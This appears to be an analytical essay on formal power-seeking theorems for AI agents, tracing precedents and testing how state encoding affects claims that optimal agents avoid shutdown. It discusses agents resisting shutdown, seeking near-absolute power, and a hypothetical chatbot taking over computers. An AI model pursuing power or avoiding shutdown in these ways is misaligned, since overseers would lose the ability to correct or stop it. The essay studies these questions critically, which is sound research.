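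The comments on Turner's post suggest two reasons why an agent might take the detour. Kosoy proposed that powerful positions may be more robust. If many routes lead out of a position, a mistake in the agent's model of its environment is less likely to cut it off from its goal. Turner agreed with another commenter that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. Both reasons concern agents that don't know everything about their environment, whereas the theorems assume complete knowledge.

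### When one set of prospects includes another

If the detour had no drawback, the left side of the altered fork would offer everything available on the right. No agent that maximises expected utility can do worse with the larger set of options. Tarsney builds his account of power from cases like this.

In Tarsney's model, the agent cares only about the final outcome, and there are at least three possible outcomes. Each position in the decision tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can produce by following a strategy or choosing at random between strategies. Tarsney considers a "random agent" whose utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change a utility function's probability, every region of possible utility functions with positive volume must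 have positive probability, and the agent must almost surely prefer some outcomes to others. The agent chooses at random between equally good options.

He defines three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose that some relation ranks one position above another, and the agent has to choose between them.

- The relation is **weakly** convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
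- It is **strictly** convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it.
- It is **absolutely** convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Such a distribution gives all members of an orbit equal weight, so Tarsney's random agent closely resembles Turner and colleagues' vote.

Under Tarsney's simplest notion of power, inclusion, one position ranks above another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that this is strictly convergent. The larger set is never worse. For any lottery that only the larger set contains, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. Together, these utility functions have positive probability, so the larger set is more likely to be better than worse.

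At the altered fork, this count gives the opposite result to Turner and colleagues'. A random agent that likes L best goes left. One that likes A or B best is indifferent, because Tarsney's model has no penalty for delay, so it goes left half the time. The total probability of going left is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, compared with 1/3 in the limit that Turner and colleagues use. Any penalty for delay, however small, would make all the indifferent agents go right. Tarsney's model could represent the delay by treating "A after two steps" and "A after three steps" as different outcomes, but then neither set of outcomes would include the other.

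Inclusion isn't absolutely convergent, because the additional lotteries may be useless to a particular agent. Tarsney therefore defines a more demanding relation, interiority, which is absolutely convergent. It requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes, each with a probability of 1/3, and can't change these probabilities. In a second position, it could raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.4, lowering the other two to 0.3 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes would prefer the second position, since it could make its favourite outcome more likely.

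An agent would also take some risk to reach the better position. If it values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the original position is worth 0.5 and the better one 0.55, so it would accept up to a 9% chance of ending up with the worthless outcome instead.

### The charge of triviality

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks results of this kind can be too easy to establish. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then of course power is useful, and the thesis is uninteresting because it follows so easily from the definition.

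Tarsney admits that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but denies that they are tautologies. He notes that Gallow was discussing an agent's ability to achieve its particular ends, whereas his own relations don't refer to the agent's ends. He gives two reasons to find the results interesting. First, the results show that agents may accept a loss or run a risk to gain power, and that interiority guarantees this for almost every agent if the loss is small enough. Second, they cover several of the aims on the usual lists.

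Information is the clearest of these, because an agent can always ignore free information, so it loses none of its lotteries and may gain some. This is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. Money, energy and computing power come under interiority if they help with any goal, though Tarsney says this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

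The case for survival is more doubtful. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney suggests that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. If so, the surviving agent's options include the destroyed agent's only option. But at the original fork, an agent that goes right can no longer reach shutdown, so we can't compare the two sides by whether one's options include the other's.

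I think Tarsney's reply succeeds for the cases his relations cover, but they cover few. He says real agents will rarely if ever face options ranked by inclusion or interiority, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is hardly ever free. The comparison defends his results as idealisations, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will do when each option has something the other lacks.

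Turner and colleagues open Appendix B by rejecting the suspicion that optimal policies tautologically seek POWER. Power and choice have separate definitions, so the link between them needs a proof. Because the link fails in some environments, it can't be a tautology.

### Comparing options that are not nested

Tarsney argues that if we don't know an agent's goals, how powerful it is shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. This lets him compare options like {L} and {A, B}, using a relation he calls permuted inclusion. Position X ranks above position Y if relabelling the outcomes turns Y's lotteries into some, but not all, of X's. Swapping L and A turns {L} into {A}, which is part of {A, B}, so the junction ranks above L.

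By the same symmetry argument that supports the orbit theorems, permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. However, it isn't strictly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, an agent can go up, which leads to a single lottery, or down, where it chooses between two:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

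Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery reached by going up into one of the two reached by going down, so down ranks higher. Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so it can't affect the choice. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so agents are no more likely to choose down than up.

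Only agents that would have gone down anyway choose the second lottery, and it makes them better off. With independent uniform utilities, it raises the average value of going down from 0.500 to 0.528, while the average value of going up stays at 0.500. As with the door out of L, the extra option raises the average without changing which way any agent goes.

Tarsney restores strict convergence with permuted interiority, which requires the relabelled lotteries to lie in the interior of the larger set. Permuted interiority can't be absolutely convergent, because the relabelling does not depend on what a particular agent wants. An agent that cares mostly about L will choose a lottery that strongly favours L over a wider range of lotteries that all favour A.

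| Relation | Highest grade that Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strict |
| Interiority | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Strict |

### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. It would be more useful to score every position so that the scores predicted which of two a random agent was more likely to choose. Tarsney considers scoring a position by finding the highest probability the agent could give each possible event (any set of outcomes) from there, then averaging over events. This would rank every pair and roughly match the intuitive idea of power. But he proves that no complete ranking can be weakly convergent if its strict preferences are also strictly convergent.

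His proof compares two positions that offer different kinds of control. With ten outcomes they work like this:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/4, and the other nine have a probability of 1/12 each.

Which is better depends on how hard the agent is to please.

| Agent's utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
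|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is happy with almost anything wants protection from the one bad outcome. An agent that is happy with almost nothing wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Permuting the utilities doesn't help, because every member of the first agent's orbit prefers the veto and every member of the second's prefers the boost. So neither position is better for most goals in Turner and colleagues' sense either. (These two distributions rule out most utility functions, which breaks one of Tarsney's conditions, but distributions that satisfy it can come as close to them as we like.)

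Choosing a distribution over the utilities settles how the boost and the veto compare. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform, the boost is worth an average of 0.568 and the veto 0.545, and about 89% of agents prefer the boost.

Tarsney gives other examples besides agents that are easy or hard to please. An agent that finds most outcomes about equally good, with a few exceptions, will want control over the exceptions. An agent that divides outcomes into a good half and a bad half will want to be sure of getting a good outcome, but won't care much which one.

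### Absolute power

A position of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. It makes every possible lottery available, so it is at least as good as any other position for every expected-utility maximiser, whether easy or hard to please. Real agents could never have quite this much control, but expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

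Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more informative about AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

The agent's goals matter again, however, if its attempt to get absolute power can fail. Suppose that an agent with the boost can try for absolute power, and that failure is worth 0. The hard-to-please agent in the table should try if its chance of success is above 25%, while the easy-to-please agent should try only if its chance is above 92%, because it is already doing well. Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent would be to accept such a gamble, and says that answering this would require well-motivated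 assumptions about the agent's goals and how bad failure would be.

Absolute power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He expects one agent's power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he doesn't prove when an agent that seeks power for itself would also have reason to take it from others.

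## Which parts of the power-seeking result were new

In the abstract of the conference paper, Turner and colleagues claim to have developed "the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies", meaning what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. They don't claim to be the first to put a value on open options or to give a formal reason why a machine might resist being switched off. They cite two earlier models of the shutdown problem, Soares and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

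The result has five parts with quite different histories:

| Part of the result | Closest earlier work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a position by its average optimal value | Menu choice in economics | Anticipated |
| Extra options never lower the score | Menu choice in economics | Anticipated |
| Many different goals favour the same behaviour | The theory of economic growth | Partly anticipated |
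| Comparing sets of options by permuting goals | The theory of search algorithms | Partly anticipated |
| Deriving the tendency from the graph of an MDP | Planning methods that count end states | No precedent found |

The graph of an MDP shows which states lead to which. "No precedent found" is a weaker claim than "new", because someone in another field may have proved the same result in different terms.

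### What each tradition claims

The differences in how the three traditions use open options become clear if we change the fork slightly, so that the agent can wait at the junction as long as it likes before going to A or B.

A robot built to maximise empowerment will wait at the junction forever, because from there it can bring about three different outcomes, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment, and taking either exit would leave it with zero. The economist's traveller waits only until she learns what A and B are worth to her. An agent with a known reward function goes to the resting place with the highest reward, and the theorems are about how many reward functions have that place on the right.

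Empowerment is a proposed goal for agents. The proposal fails if animals don't pursue that goal, or if robots that pursue it do badly. Option value corrects one decision-maker's estimate of what a choice is worth to her, and the correction is only as accurate as the probabilities and payoffs she assumes. The power-seeking theorems describe what agents with many other goals would do. Nobody disputes the proofs, but applying them to a real agent requires assumptions about its environment and how it makes decisions.

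This difference came up when a reader of Turner's first post on the theorems suggested that the same mathematics could be good news. If most goals favour keeping options open, we should expect AI systems to avoid irreversible changes, which is what people want from them. Turner replied with the example of an agent moving through a tree of choices. At each branching point, most goals lead it to the branch with the most end points, but under every policy it finishes at a single end point with no options left.

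Another reader pointed to *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), in which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer simulated simple mechanical systems with a force pushing them towards states with more possible future paths. Some of the systems did things that looked intelligent, such as using tools. This approach is closer to empowerment than to the theorems, because the push towards those states is built in. Turner thought the paper had the causation backwards. In his view, pursuing goals tends to produce power-seeking, so power-seeking is evidence of intelligence rather than its source.

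### The measure and the value of extra options

Kreps used the formula for average optimal value in 1979, averaging over one person's unknown tastes instead of reward functions, and Arrow proposed it as a measure of freedom in 1995. POWER corrects the formula for the current state's reward and the discount rate. These corrections matter when choices are made in sequence, but they don't change the idea.

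Others in reinforcement learning had also come close to it. In the 2019 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues credit the informal definition of power, the ability to achieve goals in general, to work that Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter published earlier that year. Turner notes in his thesis that Tom Schaul and co-authors had already described value functions as capturing an agent's ability to achieve different goals. It is a small step from that description to averaging value functions over goals.

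The 2019 version compares POWER with several alternatives, most of them from network theory. A count of immediate successors leaves out what happens later. A network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its states, leaves out local detail. Closeness centrality, which scores a state by its distance from the others, doesn't reflect whether the agent can stay where it wants to be. POWER measures control better than all of these. However, none of the alternatives is an average over goals, so the comparison doesn't include POWER's closest relative, which is in economics.

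The result that extra options can't lower the score is the least original part, since Kreps had already made it a condition on how people rank menus. In the later paper, it is the special case of the permutation results where the permutation leaves every state in place, and Turner and colleagues use it that way in Appendix B.

### Goals that share a tendency

The earliest of the "power-seeking theorems" that Tarsney lists is in Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's 2016 paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the environment consists of separate regions. The agent allocates resources among them, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources generate more resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utility it gets from each region.

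"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" focuses on an agent that is indifferent to one region, such as the one where people live. Suppose an agent cares only about a workshop, where each unit of resources is worth 1 to it. Stripping a nearby meadow uses 2 units and yields 5, so the best plan is to strip it and use the extra 3 units in the workshop. This holds whatever the agent is building, as long as more resources help. Even an agent that places some value on an intact meadow will strip it if that value is less than 3.

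This is a formal result about a wide class of goals, published five years before the conference paper. But it doesn't establish how large the class is. An agent that cares enough about the meadow leaves it alone, and nothing in the model indicates whether such agents are common or rare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't permute the agent's concerns, which would give a partial answer if the two regions were exactly alike, since an agent that cared only about the meadow would strip the workshop.

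Turnpike theory is older and goes further in one respect. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the idea in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). Turner and colleagues cite a later work, Lionel McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976). The name comes from driving. Back roads are fine for a short trip, but on a long one it makes sense to go out of your way to reach the motorway, almost regardless of where you are going.

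The economic version concerns a country that uses goods to produce more goods. Some mix of goods grows fastest. Under suitable conditions on technology, the best plan for a long enough period keeps the economy near that mix for all but a limited number of years, whatever final mix the planners want. The economy moves away from it only towards the end.

Suppose, for example, that someone will eventually want her savings in one of three forms, each growing at 5% a year. A fourth form, which she doesn't want for its own sake, grows at 10%, but moving into it and out again costs a fifth of the total.

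| Years until she needs the savings | Growth if she goes straight to the form she wants | Growth if she uses the fourth form first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 times | 1.17 times |
| 5 | 1.28 times | 1.29 times |
| 20 | 2.65 times | 5.38 times |

From five years on, she should use the fourth form whichever of the three she wants in the end. Turner and colleagues describe turnpike theory as showing that certain paths of accumulation "are more likely to be optimal than others". That understates it, because the conclusion in the example holds for every final goal, while the orbit theorems guarantee theirs only for at least half of the goals that aren't indifferent.

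The stronger conclusion depends on growth. The altered fork also offered a detour through L, but passing through L did not improve A or B, so an agent that preferred A or B had no reason to take it. Turnpike theorems give conditions under which a detour is worthwhile, but they require detailed assumptions about production. The orbit theorems don't need those assumptions, and they apply to environments where nothing accumulates.

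Andrew Critch, one of the paper's co-authors, asked Turner what is converging in "instrumental convergence", since optimal policies are simply optimal and don't approach anything. Turner agreed and for a while preferred the term "robustly instrumental", though Turner's thesis went back to "convergently instrumental". The word "convergence" would fit turnpike theory in growth economics, where plans with different destinations do approach the same path.

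Formal versions of the idea that many goals share a means existed long before 2021. These precedents prove that all the goals in some class share a means, but they provide no way to state a claim about "most" goals, so the reader has to judge how much the class leaves out.

### Permutations before the orbit theorems

Computer scientists were counting over permuted goals by 2001, in work on search algorithms, which look for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one point at a time. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two algorithms that never try the same point twice do equally well on average over all possible functions on a finite set. In *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (2001), Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that this result holds for a set of functions exactly when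 the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if a function is in the set, so is every function you can get by moving its values to different points.

The orbits of reward functions that Turner and colleagues use are the smallest sets for which the no-free-lunch theorem holds.

The same sets support both a theorem that no algorithm is better than any other and a theorem that most goals favour one side. There are six ways to place rewards of 3, 1 and 0 on L, A and B, where L is on the left and A and B are on the right. The 3 is in each place equally often, so an algorithm that tries L, then A, then B needs two tries on average to find it, as does one that tries them in the reverse order. Because two of the three places are on the right, the 3 is on the right in four of the six arrangements.

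The no-free-lunch theorem compares search algorithms that can try any point next and don't know the function they are searching. The power-seeking theorem compares two actions at a fork, where one action leads to more end states and the agent knows its rewards before it moves. Both theorems treat every way of assigning the same values to points or end states as equally likely. Under that symmetry, all search orders perform equally well on average, but the action that leads to more end states is more likely to be optimal.

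Arrow's measure could already compare sets like {L} and {A, B}, but only for one given distribution over tastes. Turner and colleagues made the comparison within each orbit.

Political scientists also use permutations to measure power. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik considered voters joining in support of a bill one at a time, from most to least enthusiastic. The voter whose support makes the bill pass is pivotal, and a voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51. The shareholder with 50 votes is pivotal in four of the six orders. The other two are pivotal in one order each, so the shareholder with 49 votes has no more power than the one with a single vote.

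Each order represents an issue on which the voters' enthusiasm ranks them that way, and the index treats all orders alike because it is meant to depend on the voting rules, not on anyone's opinions. This resembles an orbit, where the rewards move around while the environment stays fixed. In the 1990s, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis raised a similar complaint, objecting to the use of such indices for the European Union because they ignore what governments want.

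The voting-power index scores voters. It doesn't compare two courses of action or predict whether a voter would seek more power. The no-free-lunch theorems don't group options by the action that leads to them. The elements of the permutation argument were already available, but neither body of work contains the inequality itself, which states that if the options behind one action include a copy of those behind another, then, excluding ties, at least half of the reward functions in every orbit favor the first action.

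### From end states to the graph of an MDP

Operational research came closest to counting the options each action leaves open. Shiv Gupta and Jonathan Rosenhead proposed robustness analysis in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (1968), for planners who must take a first step now and can decide the rest later. The planners list the end states they consider acceptable. The robustness of a first step is the fraction of these end states that can still be reached after it.

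If all three end states of the fork are acceptable, going right scores 2/3 and going left scores 1/3. These scores equal the probabilities that each move is optimal when rewards are independent and uniform and γ is 1. This follows from a theorem in the 2019 version. Turner and colleagues prove that when every path worth taking ends in a state where the agent can remain, the probability that the best path ends in a given group of those states is the group's share of all such states. They apply this to noughts and crosses, where it favours keeping the game going as long as possible.

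The robustness result also holds under some uncertainty about which end states are acceptable. If only one is acceptable, and it is equally likely to be any of the three, the average scores are still 1/3 and 2/3. The averages would be the same with two acceptable end states, because each is equally likely to be any of the three.

The match breaks down when L has a door to the junction:

| Altered fork, γ = 1 | Left | Right |
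|---|---|---|
| Robustness, all end states acceptable | 1 | 2/3 |
| POWER of the next state | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Probability of being optimal | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Robustness and POWER agree here. Both measure what a planner should do when she doesn't yet know her preferences, and going left keeps every option available to her. Rosenhead's method is a forerunner of POWER in decision trees more than of the theorems about behaviour, because it is a guide for planners and doesn't predict which step most planners with settled aims would take.

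Researchers in reinforcement learning had already looked for useful states in the graph itself. Ishai Menache, Shie Mannor and Nahum Shimkin's *Q-Cut* algorithm (2002) searches for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, and makes reaching them a subgoal. An agent in one room needs the doorway for every goal in the other. In his thesis, Turner describes such work as identifying "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier (2010) studied policies that are optimal for at least one reward function, and Turner and colleagues use a closely related idea to discard futures that no goal requires.

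In the 2019 version, Turner and colleagues described "a surprising lack of basic theory" about the set of futures a state makes available, and cited two papers, from 2007 and 2008, in which Tao Wang and co-authors had noticed the same gap. Some of the theory that Turner and colleagues added has no obvious forerunner. One theorem in the 2019 version links instrumental convergence to patience. For deterministic environments and independent, identically distributed rewards with a continuous distribution, it shows that some futures open to an agent are more likely to be optimal than others, in the sense the theorem defines, exactly when at least one path's probability of being optimal changes with the discount rate.

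In the fork, for example, the probability that right is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6. An agent that cares only about the next state is therefore equally likely to go either way, and right becomes more likely to be optimal as the agent becomes more patient. This tendency would not exist in an environment where no reward function's best policy changes with γ. Whether a best policy can change depends only on the graph, which must contain a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

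Some tendencies come from the reward distribution rather than the graph. In another of the 2019 examples, two paths are equally likely to be optimal when each state's reward is drawn from a uniform distribution. When all states share a different reward distribution, one path is more likely to be optimal at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, by as much as 53.75% to 46.25%. The later theorems avoid such cases by requiring one set of futures to contain a copy of the other, so they are less informative about environments without that symmetry.

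The power-seeking result derives from the graph which way an agent would go under most goals. None of the earlier work does this, so it is probably the most original part of the result.

### What the paper cites, and how its claims changed

Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory in both the 2019 version and the latest one. In both versions, they omit Kreps, Arrow, and the literature on real options, no-free-lunch theorems, voting power and robustness analysis. For empowerment, they rely on the review by Salge and colleagues rather than the 2005 papers. The latest version adds several applications of empowerment, including computer-game characters, an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, and a proposal by Salge and Polani (2017) to replace Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics with empowerment.

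A missing citation is weak evidence about originality, since it doesn't show whether the connection was known when the paper was written. But someone who learns about POWER from the paper will see it compared with empowerment and a handful of network measures, and could easily conclude that averaging over goals was the new idea.

The comparison with empowerment became milder over time. In 2019, Turner and colleagues put it in the main text, among the "shortcomings of existing notions", and wrote that empowerment's horizon leads to "arbitrary evaluations of control". They considered two repairs and concluded that neither was good enough. One adds up empowerment over all horizons, with later horizons counting for less. The other looks for a single policy that maximizes this total. The discounted sum indeed fails to distinguish the two railways. At γ = 0.9, it is 9 bits for each, because both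 have 1 bit at every horizon.

In the latest version, the comparison is in an appendix, along with the concession about whole trajectories. The remaining claim, that POWER fits MDPs better than empowerment does, is easier to defend than the charge that empowerment fails to measure control.

Other claims changed more. The 2019 version concludes that, at least in theory, most far-sighted agents that behaved optimally in the real world would be "malign", and says that reasonable interpretations of its theorems contradict the sceptics. The latest version says that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and calls for a rigorous discussion of whether they might. The phrase "first formal theory" is absent from the 2019 abstract and was added as the claims about real AI systems became more modest.

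### What reviewers said

Before the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, Turner reported that an earlier NeurIPS submission had received two very positive reviews and one very negative one. He thought the negative review identified real shortcomings, and said he had since corrected them. He didn't say in that account whether any reviewer had raised the question of precedents.

The fullest public review came from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, who wrote about Turner's first post roughly a year after it appeared. He called the notion of power "basically-correct" and said the proof alone made the post excellent. He criticized the use of an MDP because it treats the whole state of the world as a single object with no parts. The theorems can show that one state leads to more futures than another, but not which features of the world cause this.

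Wentworth illustrated the point with real-time strategy games, in which players gather resources and use them to create units and buildings. A player can build or destroy almost anything given enough time, and only a few resource counts limit this over the long run. He suspected that the real world is similar, in that most details of what happens nearby have no effect on anything far away, and agents with distant goals will compete to control the few that do. Such a theory would explain why resources in particular are useful, and it could begin with the structure of the world before mentioning agents.

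Turner agreed with Wentworth. He compared his theorems to the Sylow theorems, which restrict the internal structure of a group (an algebraic object that describes symmetries) based on how many elements it has. The Sylow theorems are true even if you don't know that number, but you can't use them without it. Likewise, you need to know certain facts about an environment's graph to draw conclusions about power-seeking from Turner's theorems, and we may not know those facts for the real world. His one reservation was that an agent whose utility is the same whatever happens won't compete for anything, so Wentworth's theory would have to be about what agents try to control if they care about anything distant at all.

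The review bears on originality, though neither of them mentioned this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model and turnpike theory both have the kind of structure Wentworth wanted, with separate regions and resources that move between them. Turner and colleagues left that structure out, which made their result more general but meant they could no longer say what resources are. The older work therefore better explains resource acquisition, one of the convergent aims on Bostrom's list.

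### The case for and against originality

Turner and colleagues themselves supply the best argument for originality. In 2019 they assumed that every state's reward comes from the same distribution, and explained that "if we did not assume this, we could not prove much of interest", because someone could always tailor a distribution to favour any part of the environment. Earlier work made that belief reasonable, since Kreps leaves {L} and {A, B} unranked and Arrow needs probabilities to rank them. Two years later they proved a theorem that covers every distribution by asking how many of a distribution's permutations favour each action, instead of which action the distribution itself favours. Turner and Tadepalli then found that the argument doesn't require optimal agents, which suggests that it captures something more general than a property of average value.

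A critic can reply that the theorem takes only a few lines to prove once the right sets are defined, and that computer scientists had defined them twenty years earlier. The proof starts with Arrow's measure, treats each possible path as an item on a menu, and replaces the single distribution with a set that is closed under permutation. Swapping L and A then completes it. The MDP specifies exactly which paths are available, but the theorems require the paths on one side to match paths on the other, and few environments meet that condition. Where the paths do match, the conclusion is often one that nobody doubted, such as that a player with thousands of ways to continue will usually prefer one of them to dying immediately.

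The critic is right that the ingredients were already known, but a result with a short proof can still be new. The no-free-lunch theorems are also easy to prove once someone thinks to ask the question. For twenty years, people who knew about permuted functions used them to show that no search method is best overall. They did not ask where the best points lie when some choices lead to more points than others.

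The claim in the abstract therefore holds up, provided that "statistical tendencies" and "optimal policies" are read strictly. The looser versions in circulation do not, because others had proved decades before Turner and colleagues that open options have value, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already given a formal model of instrumental convergence. The abstract's claim would fail if an earlier theorem had counted permuted goals over a tree of choices. Operational research is the most likely place to look for one, since Rosenhead's planners were already counting end states in such trees in 1968.

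## How the count depends on what is treated as a separate option

Rosenhead's planners had to decide what to treat as a single end state before they could count end states. The fork has three end states only because shutdown counts as one, and a modeller could have drawn it differently. For example, if the machine has a status light, an agent that goes left might reach a landing where it chooses which colour the light will show after shutdown. With three colours, L becomes three end states, L1, L2 and L3, although nobody cares about the colour.

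With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, going left compares with going right as follows:

| Colours to choose from | Reward functions that favour left | POWER at the landing | Empowerment at the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 60% | 0.750 | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 83% | 0.909 | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 98% | 0.990 | 6.64 bits |

The junction stays at 0.667 and 1 bit however many colours there are, so the two sides are equal with two colours, and left scores higher on every measure with three. The orbit theorems also switch from favouring right to favouring left. Swapping the junction with the landing, A with L1 and B with L2 maps everything on the right to part of what is on the left. By Proposition 6.9, going left is then at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, at every discount rate.

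The proof is still sound, but most of the goals it counts now depend on the colour of the light. Suppose a goal gives 1 to shutdown in any colour, 3 to A and 0 to B, so that going right is best. There are 20 ways to arrange those five rewards among the five end states. Going left is best in the 12 arrangements that give the 3 to one of the three shutdown states. Only two of the 20 give shutdown the same reward in every colour, and going right is best in both.

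If the machine chose the colour at random, the landing would keep a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of 0. With three colours, the share of reward functions favouring left would fall from 33% to 28%, because the expected reward for going left would be the average of three rewards, which beats the better of A and B less often than a single reward does.

### Who decides what a state is

Several people told Turner that examples like this make the power-seeking theorems depend on subjective modelling choices. He used to agree, but later argued against this view in *MDPs are not subjective*. Anyone who builds an agent has to decide what it receives as its state and which outputs count as actions. If what the agent sees next depends only on its current state and action, those decisions and the dynamics of the task determine the MDP.

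Turner uses Pac-Man as an example. A critic might say that being caught by the red ghost is actually 5 googolplex different end states that look alike to us. Turner answers that this is a checkable claim about the agent's input, and that it is false. He accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would offer so many choices.

On this view, shutdown has three states if the agent's input includes the colour of the light, and one if it doesn't. Whether the input includes the colour is a matter of fact, but it may have nothing to do with anyone's goals. What counts as a separate state also affects the count on the side with more options. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game, so dying now and dying round the next corner are different end states. If every death led to the same blank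 screen, then at γ = 1 avoiding the ghost could be better for most goals only if Pac-Man had ways to survive indefinitely.

A commenter on the forum version, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, objected that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the design of the agent's interface. A designer could reduce everything that happens after Pac-Man escapes to one state called "live happily ever after", and escaping would then no longer count as seeking power. Turner replied that he didn't claim there was one correct encoding. To make a prediction, he would consider the encodings that engineers might actually use, choose a distribution over reward functions for each, and apply the theorems. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he wasn't yet claiming that it would.

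An objection about records of the past prompted Turner's post. A reader who posts as Ofer imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two histories lead to the same state, and the environment becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere.

The results for the fork change substantially if the state includes a log of every button press. Suppose the agent has two buttons in every state, including L, where pressing them changes only the log. After ten presses there are 1,024 possible logs, half of which begin with left. With independent, identically distributed rewards, the two first moves are now equally likely to be optimal, and POWER is equal on both sides. An agent in L has ten bits of ten-step empowerment, because its next ten presses can produce any of 1,024 different logs.

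Ofer's more realistic example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text exchanged so far. If the chatbot can keep writing after the customer has closed the browser, nothing it writes can reduce its options, so POWER never varies. Turner agreed, and concluded that no kind of message would be useful for most goals in that environment. Ofer pointed out that a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might still do best by writing something that lets it take over computers. The two claims are compatible because Ofer was considering one reward function and Turner was counting all of them.

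### Dreamland

Thorstad uses duplication to pose a dilemma for the argument about shutdown. He starts with Turner and colleagues' environment, where an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

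A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can stay in any of them. By the same theorem that favours the right room over the left, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room, for most reward distributions. With 100 dream states, identically distributed continuous rewards and γ = 1, at least 96% of agents would enter Dreamland and stay, because it has 100 of the 104 states in Dreamland and the two rooms, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

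Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible responses, and that both are costly:

- **They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland.** The danger is then easy to remove, since designers could offer every agent a Dreamland and tell it how to get there.
- **They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly.** Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the style of counting that led to the conclusion about shutdown. If a hundred dream states are no more attractive than one shutdown state, the fact that shutdown is a single state tells us little about whether agents will avoid it.

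Turner's reply about encodings doesn't remove the problem. Someone could build Dreamland and let the agent observe which state it is in, so Dreamland isn't just shutdown described differently. His remarks about the 5 googolplex deaths commit him to the first response, at least for reward functions that can distinguish the dream states.

But the first response doesn't make Dreamland a practical remedy. Most of the reward functions that favour it depend on which sheep-counting process is running. A robot rewarded only for fetching coffee gains nothing from any of these processes, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid being switched off.

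One can defend the second response by changing the model, without changing the theorems or their proofs. A state space should record only differences that a goal could depend on. Under that rule, the dream states merge into one, as do the three colours of the status light. Then, in every orbit, at least twice as many reward functions favour going right at the fork as going left.

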